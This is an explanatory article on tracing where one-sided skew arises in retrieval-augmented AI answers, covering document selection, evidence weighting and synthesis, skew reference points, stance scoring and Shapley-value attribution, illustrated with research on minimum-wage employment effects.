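# Locating where bias enters in retrieval-augmented answers

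## What a retrieval-augmented answer is and where it can become skewed

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system combined a retriever, which picks documents for a query, with a generator, the language model that reads them and writes the answer. This lets a model use material that wasn't in its training data, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. AI search products apply the method to the open web. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe these products as selecting, synthesising and citing sources for the user, whereas older search engines returned a list of links for the user to read.

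A one-sided answer to a disputed question may result from which documents the system retrieved, how much weight each one got, or how the model summarized them. The finished text can look the same in all three cases.

### From question to cited answer

Economists still disagree about whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains to $20 an hour. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) estimates that after two years employment in the sector was about 3.5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) uses the same two sets of employment data and gets estimates that centre near zero. Economists also disagree about method. *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*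 (Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, 2026) re-examines the research designs behind two prominent findings of little or no job loss. A system answering this question therefore has serious documents on both sides to draw from.

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its documents into passages and stores them in an index. Lewis and colleagues, for example, cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words each. This step can already skew an answer by separating an estimate from its uncertainty range. *Effects on Employment and Family Income of Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage*, a 2019 report by the US Congressional Budget Office, gives a median estimate that a $15 federal minimum wage would leave 1.3 million workers jobless. The next lines give a two-thirds chance that the figure is between about zero and 3.7 million. If the system cuts between those sentences, one passage will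 have the estimate without the range.

The system may search with the user's question as written or have a model rewrite it first, perhaps as "minimum wage job loss". *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), describes one form of rewriting in which the model writes a hypothetical answer and the system looks for documents that resemble it.

The retriever then scores passages against the query. Word-match retrieval, of which BM25 is the standard formula, rewards passages that share terms with the query and uses statistics such as how often a term occurs. An embedder works differently. It turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers (vectors) and compares those, so a passage can score well without sharing a single word with the query. In the retriever that Lewis and colleagues used, the probability of picking passage *z* for query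 *x* is

*p*(*z* | *x*) ∝ exp( **d**(*z*) · **q**(*x*) )

where **d**(*z*) and **q**(*x*) are the two vectors and the dot product is large when they point the same way.

The choice between word matching and embedding matters for the wage question. *Myth or Measurement* (Neumark and Shirley, 2021), a review that finds mostly negative effects on employment, has the phrase "job loss" in its title. Dube's abstract contains neither word and uses "employment own-wage elasticity" and "separation rate" instead. A word-matcher that searches titles and abstracts for "job loss" therefore matches Neumark and Shirley's paper but not Dube's. The abstract by Clemens and colleagues also lacks both words, so the mismatch depends on vocabulary rather than on which side a paper is on. An embedder may close the gap, though it can have biases of its own.

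Many systems run both methods and merge the rankings. A second model, the reranker, may then reorder the best candidates before the system keeps the top few. These steps all select for relevance. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factual Yet One-Sided* that every document can be highly relevant to a question while the set as a whole covers one side of it.

The surviving passages and the question go into the context, which is the text given to the generator. The generator writes its answer from this context and, in most search products, adds citations to some of its statements.

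A search agent turns this linear sequence into a loop. The model writes a query, looks at the results, opens some of them, and then either searches again or answers, based on what it has read. According to Tang and colleagues, the difference is that the model chooses the steps as it goes, whereas the designer of a fixed pipeline sets them in advance. Early documents can therefore influence which later ones the agent sees, which makes agents harder to diagnose.

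### Selection, weighting and synthesis

Suppose a system returns this answer: "Raising the minimum wage costs jobs. Two years after California's rise to $20, fast-food employment was about 3.5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and the published US research shows a clear preponderance of negative estimates." It cites Clemens and colleagues for the 3.5 percent figure and Neumark and Shirley for the claim about published research. The system could have arrived at this answer in at least three different ways.

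**Document selection** is the stage that determines what the generator reads, through the search queries, the ranking of results, and the choices of which documents to open and when to stop searching. The system may have fetched only the two papers it cites. Perhaps the rewritten query favoured them, Dube's paper ranked sixth when the system kept five, or an agent saw Dube's title in the results and never opened the paper. In any of these cases, the generator fairly summarized a one-sided set of papers.

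**Evidence weighting** is how strongly each document the generator read influences the answer. Suppose the context also held Dube's paper and *Own-Wage Elasticity* (Dube and Zipperer, 2024), a review of 88 studies that finds fairly modest effects on jobs. Selection would then be balanced, but the generator could still base its answer on the other two papers, perhaps because they came first in the context, and write much the same answer as it would if the two added papers were missing.

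In the original design an investigator could partly read the weights off the mathematics. One version of the system that Lewis and colleagues built ran the generator on each retrieved passage separately and added up the results:

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Here *y* is the answer, and the sum runs over the retrieved passages. Each term is a passage's retrieval probability times the probability of the answer given that passage alone. Systems today usually put all the passages into one prompt instead. The weighting then happens inside the model's computation, and the model doesn't output a weight for each passage.

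An answer can reasonably give its sources unequal weight. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) has graders check whether an agent weighed its sources by authority, recency, framing and type of evidence. A retriever might well return Fortune (2026), a news story about one Berkeley working paper that found no loss of employment in California. Few people would give that story as much weight as a review of 88 studies. Weighting is skewed when it departs from the weights the investigator can defend, which need not be equal.

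**Final synthesis** turns the weighed evidence into the answer's conclusion, emphasis and wording. The generator might weigh all four papers fairly and still go wrong at this step. In the two reviews, for example, Neumark and Shirley report that most estimates are negative, while Dube and Zipperer report a median own-wage elasticity of −0.13 in published studies, which they interpret to mean that job losses offset only around 13 percent of the potential gain in earnings. Both statements can be true of the same literature if most of its estimates are negative but small. If the generator finds that the effect is "negative on average, and small" but writes only "reduces employment", the answer leaves out the size of the effect.

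People do this too. Neumark and Shirley wrote their review partly because economists were summarising the same research in incompatible ways. The economists' summaries ranged from saying it was settled that minimum wages do not reduce employment to saying that most of the evidence shows harm.

The CBO report isolates synthesis even better, because with only one document there are no others to select or weigh against it. A generator given only this report could write that a $15 minimum wage would put 1.3 million people out of work, or that it would raise the pay of 17 million workers and move 1.3 million people out of poverty. Both statements match CBO's central estimates, but either one alone misrepresents the report.

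| Where the fault lies | What the generator read | What shaped its assessment | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document selection | Clemens and colleagues; Neumark and Shirley | Both papers | The papers finding small or no effects never reached the context |
| Evidence weighting | The same two, plus Dube and Dube and Zipperer | Almost entirely the first two | The generator read the other papers and barely used them |
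| Final synthesis | All four papers | All four papers | The generator turned "negative but small" into "costs jobs" |

Selection is fairly easy to separate from the other two stages, since a document either reached the context or did not. Weighting and synthesis are harder to separate because the model usually does both in one pass. When an answer omits a paper, it is hard to tell from outside the model whether the paper was given no weight or was given weight and then left out of the wording.

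### What the generator brings with it

An answer draws on the generator's weights as well as the documents. Lewis and colleagues call these weights the generator's parametric memory. They store the knowledge, and with it the leanings, that the model acquired in training. The document index is the other memory, and engineers can replace it without retraining the model. The generator's answer when it is given no documents is called its closed-book answer, and it shows an investigator parametric memory by itself. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measure a model's own leaning in this way. In one of their test questions, about the minimum wage, the model must choose between a statement that an increase improves living standards for low-income workers and a statement that it brings job losses and hinders small businesses.

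A bias in the model's memory can affect any of the three stages. If the system searches with a hypothetical answer, the model's prior opinion becomes part of the query, and the retriever looks for text that resembles it. During weighting, the model may give more weight to papers that agree with that opinion. During synthesis, it may add a conclusion that none of the documents contains. Yang and colleagues note that when the model's memory and the documents lean the same way, the answer may reflect both.

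So if the model also answers "yes, it costs jobs" without any documents, that is only weak evidence that the answer came from the model's memory, because the documents might have led a model with no prior leaning to the same answer.

### Skew is not the same as error

Skew here means a systematic departure of documents or answers from a stated reference point, towards one side, group or source. The reference point need not be an even split, which would mislead on a question with a settled answer. How to choose the reference point and score the distance from it is a separate problem.

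Yang and colleagues also specify "systematic" because they object to a system presenting the same side across a whole set of disputed questions, not to a single answer that takes a side.

A fact-checker would find no mistakes in the sample answer. The 3.5 percent figure is right, Neumark and Shirley do report mostly negative estimates, and both cited papers support the sentences they follow. But a reader would not learn that another economist studied the same policy in the same data and found almost no effect. By contrast, an answer that dated California's increase to 2023 would be wrong but not skewed.

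Standard quality checks mostly test for errors. A common one, usually called faithfulness, is whether the retrieved text supports the claims in the answer. Yang and colleagues observe that an answer can pass this check by accurately restating one-sided material. Kim and colleagues designed their test questions so that a model can lean either way without saying anything false.

### Why the answer does not reveal the stage

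The sample answer doesn't cite Dube's paper. The paper may never have been in the index, it may have ranked too low, or an agent may have stopped searching too soon. The generator may also have read the paper and discounted it, or taken it into account but left it out of the answer. The omission looks the same in every case. Tang and colleagues point out that scoring only the final answer doesn't separate evidence the system never retrieved from evidence it retrieved and ignored. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about search agents, which may fail to retrieve the opposing evidence, leave it unopened, or open it and still answer wrongly. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about long research reports, which can cite every claim properly and still rest on an unrepresentative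 set of documents.

A citation can be correct, meaning that the document supports the statement, without showing that the model relied on that document. The model may produce an answer from its training and then find a document that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) illustrates this with a question about the capital of Germany.

A log of everything the system retrieved and opened shows whether Dube's paper reached the context. To learn more about where any bias entered, an investigator has to change one part of the system, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the answer changes.

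Repairing the system requires knowing which stage introduces the bias, because a fix for one fault can leave another in place. For example, an instruction to "present both sides" cannot supply papers that the retriever never fetched. A better retriever also does little if the generator does not use half of the retrieved text.

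## Define the skew and split it across stages

Before dividing a skew among a system's stages, an investigator has to measure the total skew, which requires choosing a reference point. An answer that looks neutral against one reference point can look slanted against another.

### Choosing the reference point

The simplest reference point is an even split between sides. Gezici, Lipani and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results*, used it to test Google and Bing news results on 57 disputed topics such as abortion and medical marijuana. They chose it because some of the questions have no answer based on scientific fact, and because the alternative would have meant paying crowd workers to label every document in the full rankings. The second reason is about cost, which doesn't affect whether an even split is fair.

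That alternative is the balance of the relevant documents. Xiao and colleagues fix a candidate pool, a set of documents the system could have used, and take the average document score as the target. They count every document equally and call this a convention. An investigator could instead decide in advance to give better studies more weight, or to count copies of one source only once. The target holds only for that pool, so if the pool is lopsided, an answer that is lopsided in the same way will meet the target.

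A population share suits questions where the user treats the results as a sample. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018) gives the example of an image search for "CEO", where a user may expect the results to show roughly the true proportion of men and women among executives. For the minimum wage question, a population share would mean matching the share of people who hold each view. That is what a user wants when asking about public opinion, but probably not when asking about employment.

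The last candidate is the weight of the evidence as experts judge it.

Suppose an answer gives equal space to the claim that raising the minimum wage reduces employment and to the claim that it does not. On a scale where +1 fully supports the first claim and −1 fully opposes it, the answer scores 0. Its skew is that score minus the reference value. The reference values in this table are invented.

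| Reference point | Value | Skew of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sides | 0 | 0 |
| Relevant documents (of 20 papers, 12 support the claim, 4 oppose it, 4 are neutral) | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Population share (35 percent of the public agree, 65 percent disagree) | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Expert weighing of the evidence | +0.2 | −0.2 |

The answer is neutral by the first standard, plays down job losses by the second and fourth, and overstates them by the third.

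The usual objection to giving opposing sides equal weight is that it misrepresents settled questions. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of media bias, defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one. One of its examples is a commentator who accepted that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but thought it fine for others to keep questioning it. On this account, the problem comes from applying a rule that works for opinions to facts. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) also lists false balance as a directional bias, since it favours the fringe view. On the scale, the evidence on whether the Earth is flat sits at −1, so an answer that scores 0 has a skew of +1.

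Gezici and colleagues dealt with this by leaving topics like the flat Earth out of their test. That works for a benchmark, but a public search product has to answer whatever people ask.

Expert evidence is hard to use because someone must decide what the experts think. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) recruit panels of experts with varied professional and intellectual backgrounds and turn their reasoning into written standards. When experts still disagree about a case, a larger group considers it and decides by majority if it can't agree. Some disagreement remained even when experts applied the same written standard to judge whether AI answers about the news were neutral. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

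The candidate pool is probably the most useful reference point for tracing causes, because it contains what the system could have used. If the pool differs from the expert evidence, the investigator can record that gap separately.

### Scoring answers from −1 to +1

Yang and colleagues have a model judge label each answer pro, neutral or con with respect to a claim. These labels become +1, 0 and −1, and the stance score is their average over a set of questions:

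*s* = (1 / |*Q′*|) Σ *v*(*a*<sub>*q*</sub>)

Here *v*(*a*<sub>*q*</sub>) is the value of the answer to question *q*, and *Q′* contains only the questions that received a usable answer. Yang and colleagues leave out refusals, answers that a content filter blocked, and judge outputs that their program could not read, and report these cases separately. If they counted a refusal as 0, a system could appear more balanced just by refusing more often.

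The average can hide skews in opposite directions. A system that leans +0.6 on one question and −0.6 on another has a mean skew of 0. Gezici and colleagues therefore also report the mean of the absolute values, which shows the size of the skew but not its direction.

The measured skew also depends on whether the two sides are defined as pro and con or as liberal and conservative. In the United States, supporting legal abortion is a liberal position and supporting the Cuba embargo is a conservative one, so a consistent liberal lean can produce a pro score on the first topic and a con score on the second. Gezici and colleagues tested two search engines and found that neither leaned towards pro or con overall, but both leaned ideologically.

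Judges make mistakes, so the standard check is to compare their labels with people's. The judge Yang and colleagues used matched 45 of 50 reference labels. But a model drafted those labels before an author reviewed them, and all 50 answers came from runs without planted one-sided documents. The check is therefore weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on the slanted answers the study was about.

Judges can agree closely and still share a bias. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used three judge models whose ratings had kappa values (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.84 to 0.91. The judges then scored three control responses on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The left-leaning response averaged +50.1 and the right-leaning one −62.3, but all three judges scored the balanced response as left-leaning, at around +15.5.

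Comparisons between systems are more reliable than absolute scores. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) asked models to analyse pairs of conflict scenarios that differed only in which country was the aggressor, and had two judges rate how unevenly each model treated the countries. The judges ranked the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.93), but one gave scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than the other on a 15-point scale. Hiding the country names barely changed the main judge's scores, which makes it less likely that the judge itself favoured certain countries.

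Individual answers are harder to score. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.626 between the average score from three model judges and the average from three human annotators on 100 responses. This leaves about 60 percent of the variation in human ratings unexplained, although the test was hard because the researchers chose the condition where the judges agreed least. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) reports that human ratings follow a judge's trend but span a narrower range. People rate mild cases as more biased than the judge does and severe cases as slightly less biased, so a gap of 0.3 on the judge's scale may look smaller to readers.

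A coarse scale can miss a shift. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how models respond to users who doubt settled science, a judge using a scale from 0 to 3 detected almost no change, but a continuous measure of wording showed that one model nearly tripled its assertions of scientific consensus. The pro, neutral and con labels have the same weakness. "Reduces employment slightly" and "costs jobs" would both count as +1, so an investigator who cares about that difference needs a finer scale or a separate score for the size of the effect.

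Judges can also rate evasive responses as fair. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, a GPT-5 grader sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Errors in scoring documents also distort the reference point. Yang and colleagues describe a question about electronic voting machines for which a classifier chose two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral, giving a mean of 0. The two "opposing" documents were attacking online voting to defend voting machines, so the true mean was +0.8.

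OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) measures five kinds of bias using about 500 prompts on 100 topics. One kind, asymmetric coverage, is close to skew as defined here. But the evaluation leaves out behaviour tied to web search, because search "involves separate systems for retrieval and source selection", so a low score is no evidence about which sources ChatGPT selects when it searches. Scores run from 0 to 1 and give the amount of bias without its direction. Even the reference responses that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity don't score zero.

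### Input, output and ranking bias

The idea of splitting a skew between sources comes from research on social media search. In *Quantifying Search Bias*, Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017) asked whether slanted results on Twitter came from what people had posted or from how Twitter ranked it. To their knowledge, their framework was the first to measure the bias of ranked search results and separate its sources.

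Each tweet *i* gets a score *s*<sub>*i*</sub> between −1 (Republican) and +1 (Democratic). The input bias of a query *q* is the plain average over all *n* tweets that match it:

*IB*(*q*) = (1/*n*) Σ *s*<sub>*i*</sub>

This is the lean that a user would see, on average, in a random draw of matching tweets. The output bias describes the ranked list and gives more weight to the top. It starts from the average score of the first *r* results,

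*B*(*q*, *r*) = (1/*r*) Σ<sub>*i* ≤ *r*</sub> *s*<sub>*i*</sub>

and then averages those averages over every cut-off down to *r*:

*OB*(*q*, *r*) = (1/*r*) Σ<sub>*i* ≤ *r*</sub> *B*(*q*, *i*)

In a list of five, the first result carries about 46 percent of the weight and the last carries 4 percent. The ranking bias is whatever the ranking added:

*RB*(*q*, *r*) = *OB*(*q*, *r*) − *IB*(*q*)

Kulshrestha and colleagues applied this to 25 queries during a week in December 2015 that included a Republican and a Democratic presidential debate. They collected the top 20 results every ten minutes as the output, and more than 8.2 million tweets containing the query terms as the input.

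| Query | Input bias | Ranking bias | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic candidates (average of 3) | +0.38 | +0.14 | +0.52 |
| Republican candidates (average of 14) | +0.07 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Hillary Clinton | +0.03 | +0.18 | +0.21 |
| Donald Trump | +0.19 | +0.10 | +0.29 |
| Chris Christie | +0.27 | −0.41 | −0.14 |

On average, the ranking moved results for each party's candidates towards that party. For Republican candidates, the input leaned Democratic but the ranked results leaned Republican. Trump was an exception, because Democratic-leaning users wrote much of the content that matched his name and the ranking made it even more prominent. Small changes in a query also mattered, as the ranking moved results for "republican debate" 0.26 towards the Democrats and results for "rep debate" 0.09 towards the Republicans.

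The measured lean of the Clinton results also depends on the reference point. They lean Democratic by 0.21 against equal sides and by 0.18 against the matching tweets. But against a random sample of Twitter users, whose average score was +0.25, they lean Republican by 0.04.

Ranking bias shows where a lean arose but not why. Kulshrestha and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by number of retweets alone and got a similar ranking bias for most queries (−0.40 for Christie, for example), so popularity may account for much of the bias in Twitter's ranking.

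Kulshrestha and colleagues' scoring method doesn't carry over easily to retrieval-augmented answers. They scored each tweet by its author's politics, inferred from the accounts the author followed. These scores matched the content of strongly partisan tweets about three-quarters of the time or more, but had little or no relation to the content of mildly partisan ones. RAG investigators usually have longer texts and can score their content directly.

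The other feature is the separation between input and ranking. Twitter first gathered every tweet that contained the query and then ranked that set. Many search systems do both in one step, and Kulshrestha and colleagues concede that input and ranking bias are then hard to separate. An embedder that compares the query with every passage in the index also combines the steps, so there is no set of relevant documents to average and the investigator has to build a candidate pool.

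### A worked example

The same subtraction applies to the two stages after selection, which are weighting and synthesis. Suppose the candidate pool for the wage question holds ten papers, five scoring +1 on the claim that raising the minimum wage reduces employment and five scoring −1. The pool mean is 0, which is also the reference point. The system retrieves four papers, three at +1 and one at −1, so the retrieved mean is +0.5.

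Next, suppose the investigator estimates each paper's influence on the answer, and the three supporting papers have weights of 0.3 each while the opposing one has 0.1. Equal weights would be 0.25 each. The influence-weighted mean is 3 × 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.8. The generator then writes "raising the minimum wage costs jobs" without qualification, which scores +1.0.

| Stage | Score before | Score after | Added |
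|---|---|---|---|
| Document selection | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Evidence weighting | +0.5 | +0.8 | 0.3 |
| Final synthesis | +0.8 | +1.0 | 0.2 |

If the investigator prefers an expert reference point of, say, +0.2, the table gains a first row in which the pool contributes −0.2, and the total skew falls to 0.8. The other rows stay the same.

The parts always add up to the total, because each score in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so the matching sum is no evidence that the measurements are right. The split also assumes that every stage is scored on the same scale, but a classifier may have scored the papers and a different model the answer. If the answer's judge had an error as large as the one Khetan and Khetan found on their balanced control, about 0.15 on this scale, that error could account for most of the 0.2 assigned to synthesis.

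### Changing one part at a time

The subtraction describes a single run. It can't show what the answer would have been with different documents or a different generator, and the investigator needs to know that to choose a repair. To find out, they have to change the documents or the generator and run the system again.

Suppose the investigator prepares a balanced set of four papers, two on each side, and finds a neutral summariser, a stand-in for the generator whose answers reflect the average of the documents it reads. Weighting and synthesis now count as one component, the generator. There are four combinations to run, and the scores are averages over repeated runs:

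| | Balanced documents | Retrieved documents | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral summariser | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Actual generator | +0.2 | +1.0 | 0.8 |
| Effect of generator | 0.2 | 0.5 | |

The effect of selection now has two values, because the retrieved documents move the answer by 0.5 with the neutral summariser and by 0.8 with the actual generator. The generator's effect also depends on the documents. It is 0.2 with balanced documents and 0.5 with the retrieved ones.

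The difference between the two values is the interaction:

1.0 − 0.5 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.3

The interaction is the part of the skew that appears only when the one-sided documents are combined with the actual generator. It might arise because the generator already leans towards job losses and stops hedging when most of the documents agree, or because it leaves out a lone dissenting paper that it would have reported if there had been two. Xiao and colleagues define an interaction in the same way for search agents, between how the agent picks documents and when it stops. They treat it separately from their estimate of the pool average, which measures something different.

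The scale can distort an interaction. An answer can't score above +1, so if the generator reaches that limit, a stronger combined effect would not show up. In this example the true interaction could be larger than 0.3.

The earlier subtraction attributed 0.5 to selection and 0.5 to weighting and synthesis together. It changed the documents first, with the neutral summariser still in place, and then changed the generator. Changing the generator first attributes 0.8 to selection and 0.2 to weighting and synthesis. Both splits add up to 1.0, and nothing in the data favours one order over the other.

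### Averaging over the orders

The Shapley value settles this by averaging. The mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else has already joined. Here the members are the components of the system, and the "earnings" are the skew. Let *v*(*S*) be the skew when the components in set *S* are the actual ones and the rest are neutral stand-ins. With *n* components in the full set *N*, the share of component *i* is

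φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S* ⊆ *N* \ {*i*}</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The second bracket is the change when component *i* joins the set *S*. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the components in *S* come before *i*. With two components there are only two orders, each with a weight of one half:

φ<sub>selection</sub> = ½ (0.5 − 0) + ½ (1.0 − 0.2) = ½ (0.5) + ½ (0.8) = 0.65

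φ<sub>generator</sub> = ½ (0.2 − 0) + ½ (1.0 − 0.5) = ½ (0.2) + ½ (0.5) = 0.35

The shares add up to the full skew of 1.0. Each share is the component's effect on its own (0.5 or 0.2) plus half of the 0.3 interaction. The averaging splits the interaction equally, but no experiment has shown that the two components are equally responsible for it.

The shares also don't predict how much a repair would reduce the skew. Replacing only the retrieved documents with balanced ones lowers the answer's skew from +1.0 to +0.2, a reduction of 0.8, although selection's share is 0.65. Replacing only the generator with the neutral summariser lowers it from +1.0 to +0.5, a reduction of 0.5, although the generator's share is 0.35. A second system with no interaction, in which selection alone adds 0.65 and the generator alone adds 0.35, has the same Shapley values, but balancing its documents would leave a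 skew of 0.35 instead of 0.2.

The average can even hide a real fault. Suppose one-sided documents alone produce a skew of +0.4, and the actual generator also produces +0.4 on balanced documents. But the generator overcorrects when given one-sided documents, so the two together produce a skew of 0. Selection then has an effect of +0.4 in one order and −0.4 in the other, which gives it a Shapley value of 0. The generator's Shapley value is also 0, although replacing either selection or the generator alone would bring back a skew of +0.4.

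Both shares also depend on the stand-ins. A different balanced set or a summariser with a slight lean of its own would change all the numbers. Each added component with two versions doubles the number of combinations to run, so three components need eight. If weighting and synthesis are separate components, some of those combinations require replacing one while keeping the other, which is rarely possible when a single model does both. An investigator who has run the four combinations should report all four scores, because readers can compute the Shapley values from the scores but not the reverse.

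## Test which documents the system selects

Each step of document selection produces a list. An investigator who can see these lists can score each one to find the step where the average moves away from the reference point. The shift can come from the contents of the index, the wording of the query, skew in the retriever's rankings, or the point at which the system cuts off the list.

### Log and score each list

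The log should begin with the query the system sent, which may differ from the user's question. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, examined 80 real prompts to ChatGPT and found that 20 triggered a search, producing 42 queries in total. Only 2 of the 55 informational prompts triggered one. The sample is small, and Tannenbaum works for a company that tracks how often AI answers mention brands. Still, it is worth checking that a search took place, because without one there is no selection to test.

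The log should also list the relevant documents in the index, the documents the retriever returned with their ranks, and the documents that reached the context. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, recommend giving every web page a stable identifier to track it through retrieval, reranking and citation. Existing monitoring tools can record this.

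Suppose an index holds eight relevant papers on the minimum wage. Four score +1 on the claim that raising it reduces employment, and four score −1. A user asks what raising the minimum wage does to employment, and the system rewrites this as "minimum wage job loss". The investigator runs both queries and averages the scores at several cut-offs (the figures are invented):

| Papers kept | Mean with the user's question | Mean with the rewritten query |
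|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | +0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that the index is balanced. If the system keeps four papers, the rewrite has moved the mean from 0 to +0.5. If the user's own question had also given +0.5, the rewrite would not be the cause, and the investigator would examine the retriever next.

### What the index contains

To check the index, an investigator compares it with a candidate pool compiled from other sources, such as the reference lists of published reviews. If Dube's paper is in the pool but not in the index, no query will retrieve it.

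*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of documents for a public service in Iceland that answers questions about the European Union. The system answered the same 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles by experts and once from the open web. Expert reviewers flagged at least one cited source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they reviewed, mostly as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the curated articles far less often, and only for being out of date. Those articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so they often had nothing on Iceland's upcoming referendum.

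This comparison changed more than the index. An embedder picked the curated articles, but in web mode the model wrote its own queries and chose its own pages. To isolate the effect of the index, an investigator has to keep the query and the retriever fixed and change only the documents.

### How the query is worded

The opposite test balances the index and varies the query. For *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) assembled about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles on each story. They then used a language model to write 3,723 pairs of queries. Both queries in a pair covered the same story from the same angle, but one was phrased as a left-leaning user might ask it and the other as a right-leaning user might.

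One story was about a CBO report on a $10.10 federal minimum wage. The left-leaning query on fairness asks whether the increase is a fair way to reduce inequality, and the right-leaning one asks whether it would distribute job losses unfairly.

The lean of a result list is the average score of its articles, where right-leaning articles score +1, centrist ones 0 and left-leaning ones −1. Tang, Deas and colleagues measured the lean of the top ten results from five embedders and BM25, using the query pairs in which both queries retrieved another article on the same story. With all six retrievers, the right-leaning query's list leaned further right than the other list in the pair, by an average of between 0.023 and 0.045.

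This effect is small, but it persisted at every cut-off from 5 to 100 articles. Swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one in a list of ten changes the lean by 0.2, so the difference amounts to one such swap in every four to nine pairs.

The gaps were larger, from 0.069 to 0.195, for 2,552 real questions from two political forums on Reddit. But liberals and conservatives ask about different subjects, and for this test the researchers scored only the relevant articles, often just one or two per list. When they scored all ten results, the gaps fell to between 0.009 and 0.056 because most of the articles were off topic. An investigator should report the mean both with and without off-topic documents.

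Retrievers might be responding to partisan vocabulary rather than to a query's slant. Tang, Deas and colleagues scored how partisan each query's words were and adjusted for this. After the adjustment, the gaps on the paired queries were still between 0.018 and 0.038, which they take as evidence of an effect beyond surface vocabulary. However, BM25 can only match words, and its gap barely fell, from 0.043 to 0.038. The adjustment must therefore miss some effects of vocabulary, and the embedders' remaining gaps may also come partly from words.

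The wording of a question can affect which documents a retriever selects even when the question has no political slant. In the same study, all six retrievers ranked the correct doctor-written answer lower when a health question was rewritten with features of African American Language. The rewrites contained some garbled text, which probably exaggerated the effect, but five of the six retrievers also did significantly worse on real questions in that dialect.

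Some sensitivity to wording is desirable, since a person who asks about job losses should get papers about them. The case for calling it a fault is stronger when the system's own rewrite of the query introduces the slant, as in the invented example. Agents that rewrite their queries as they read need a separate test.

### What the retriever prefers

A retriever may also give higher scores to documents for reasons unrelated to the question, such as their length. Comparing ordinary short and long documents won't isolate this preference, because they also differ in subject and quality. Researchers instead make matched pairs, two versions of a document that differ in one feature, and score both against the same query. If *M*(*q*, *d*) is the retriever's score for document *d*, the preference is the average of

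*M*(*q*, *d*<sub>1</sub>) − *M*(*q*, *d*<sub>2</sub>)

over many pairs. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, did this with 250 queries for each feature:

| Feature | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Only the sentence with the answer | The same sentence followed by the rest of the document |
| Early | Answer sentence at the start | Answer sentence at the end |
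| Literal | The name as it appears in the query | Another form of the same name |
| Repetitive | Answer sentence plus two that repeat the name | Answer sentence plus two that don't |

The embedders gave version 1 the higher score on average for every feature, although both versions contained the answer.

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the features. In each pair, one document repeated the name but had no answer, and the other had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. The eight retrievers preferred the document with the answer in only 0.4 to 8 percent of pairs. This shows that such preferences can outweigh an answer, but not how often they do, because few real documents look like either of these.

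These preferences skew the selection toward one side only if the preferred feature is more common in that side's documents. For example, if the papers that report job losses do so in their first sentence and the other papers give their results near the end, a preference for early text would look like a preference for job losses. To test this, an investigator can move the findings to the same place in every paper and run the query again.

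The position effect is larger in longer documents. *PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten embedders retrieved documents with the answer at different positions. It grouped the documents by length, because late answers tend to occur in long documents, which embedders handle worse anyway. In documents of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), performance was on average 18 percent lower at the worst position than at the best. In documents of 1,536 to 2,048 tokens, it was 41 percent lower. A system that cuts its documents into short passages should therefore show a smaller position effect.

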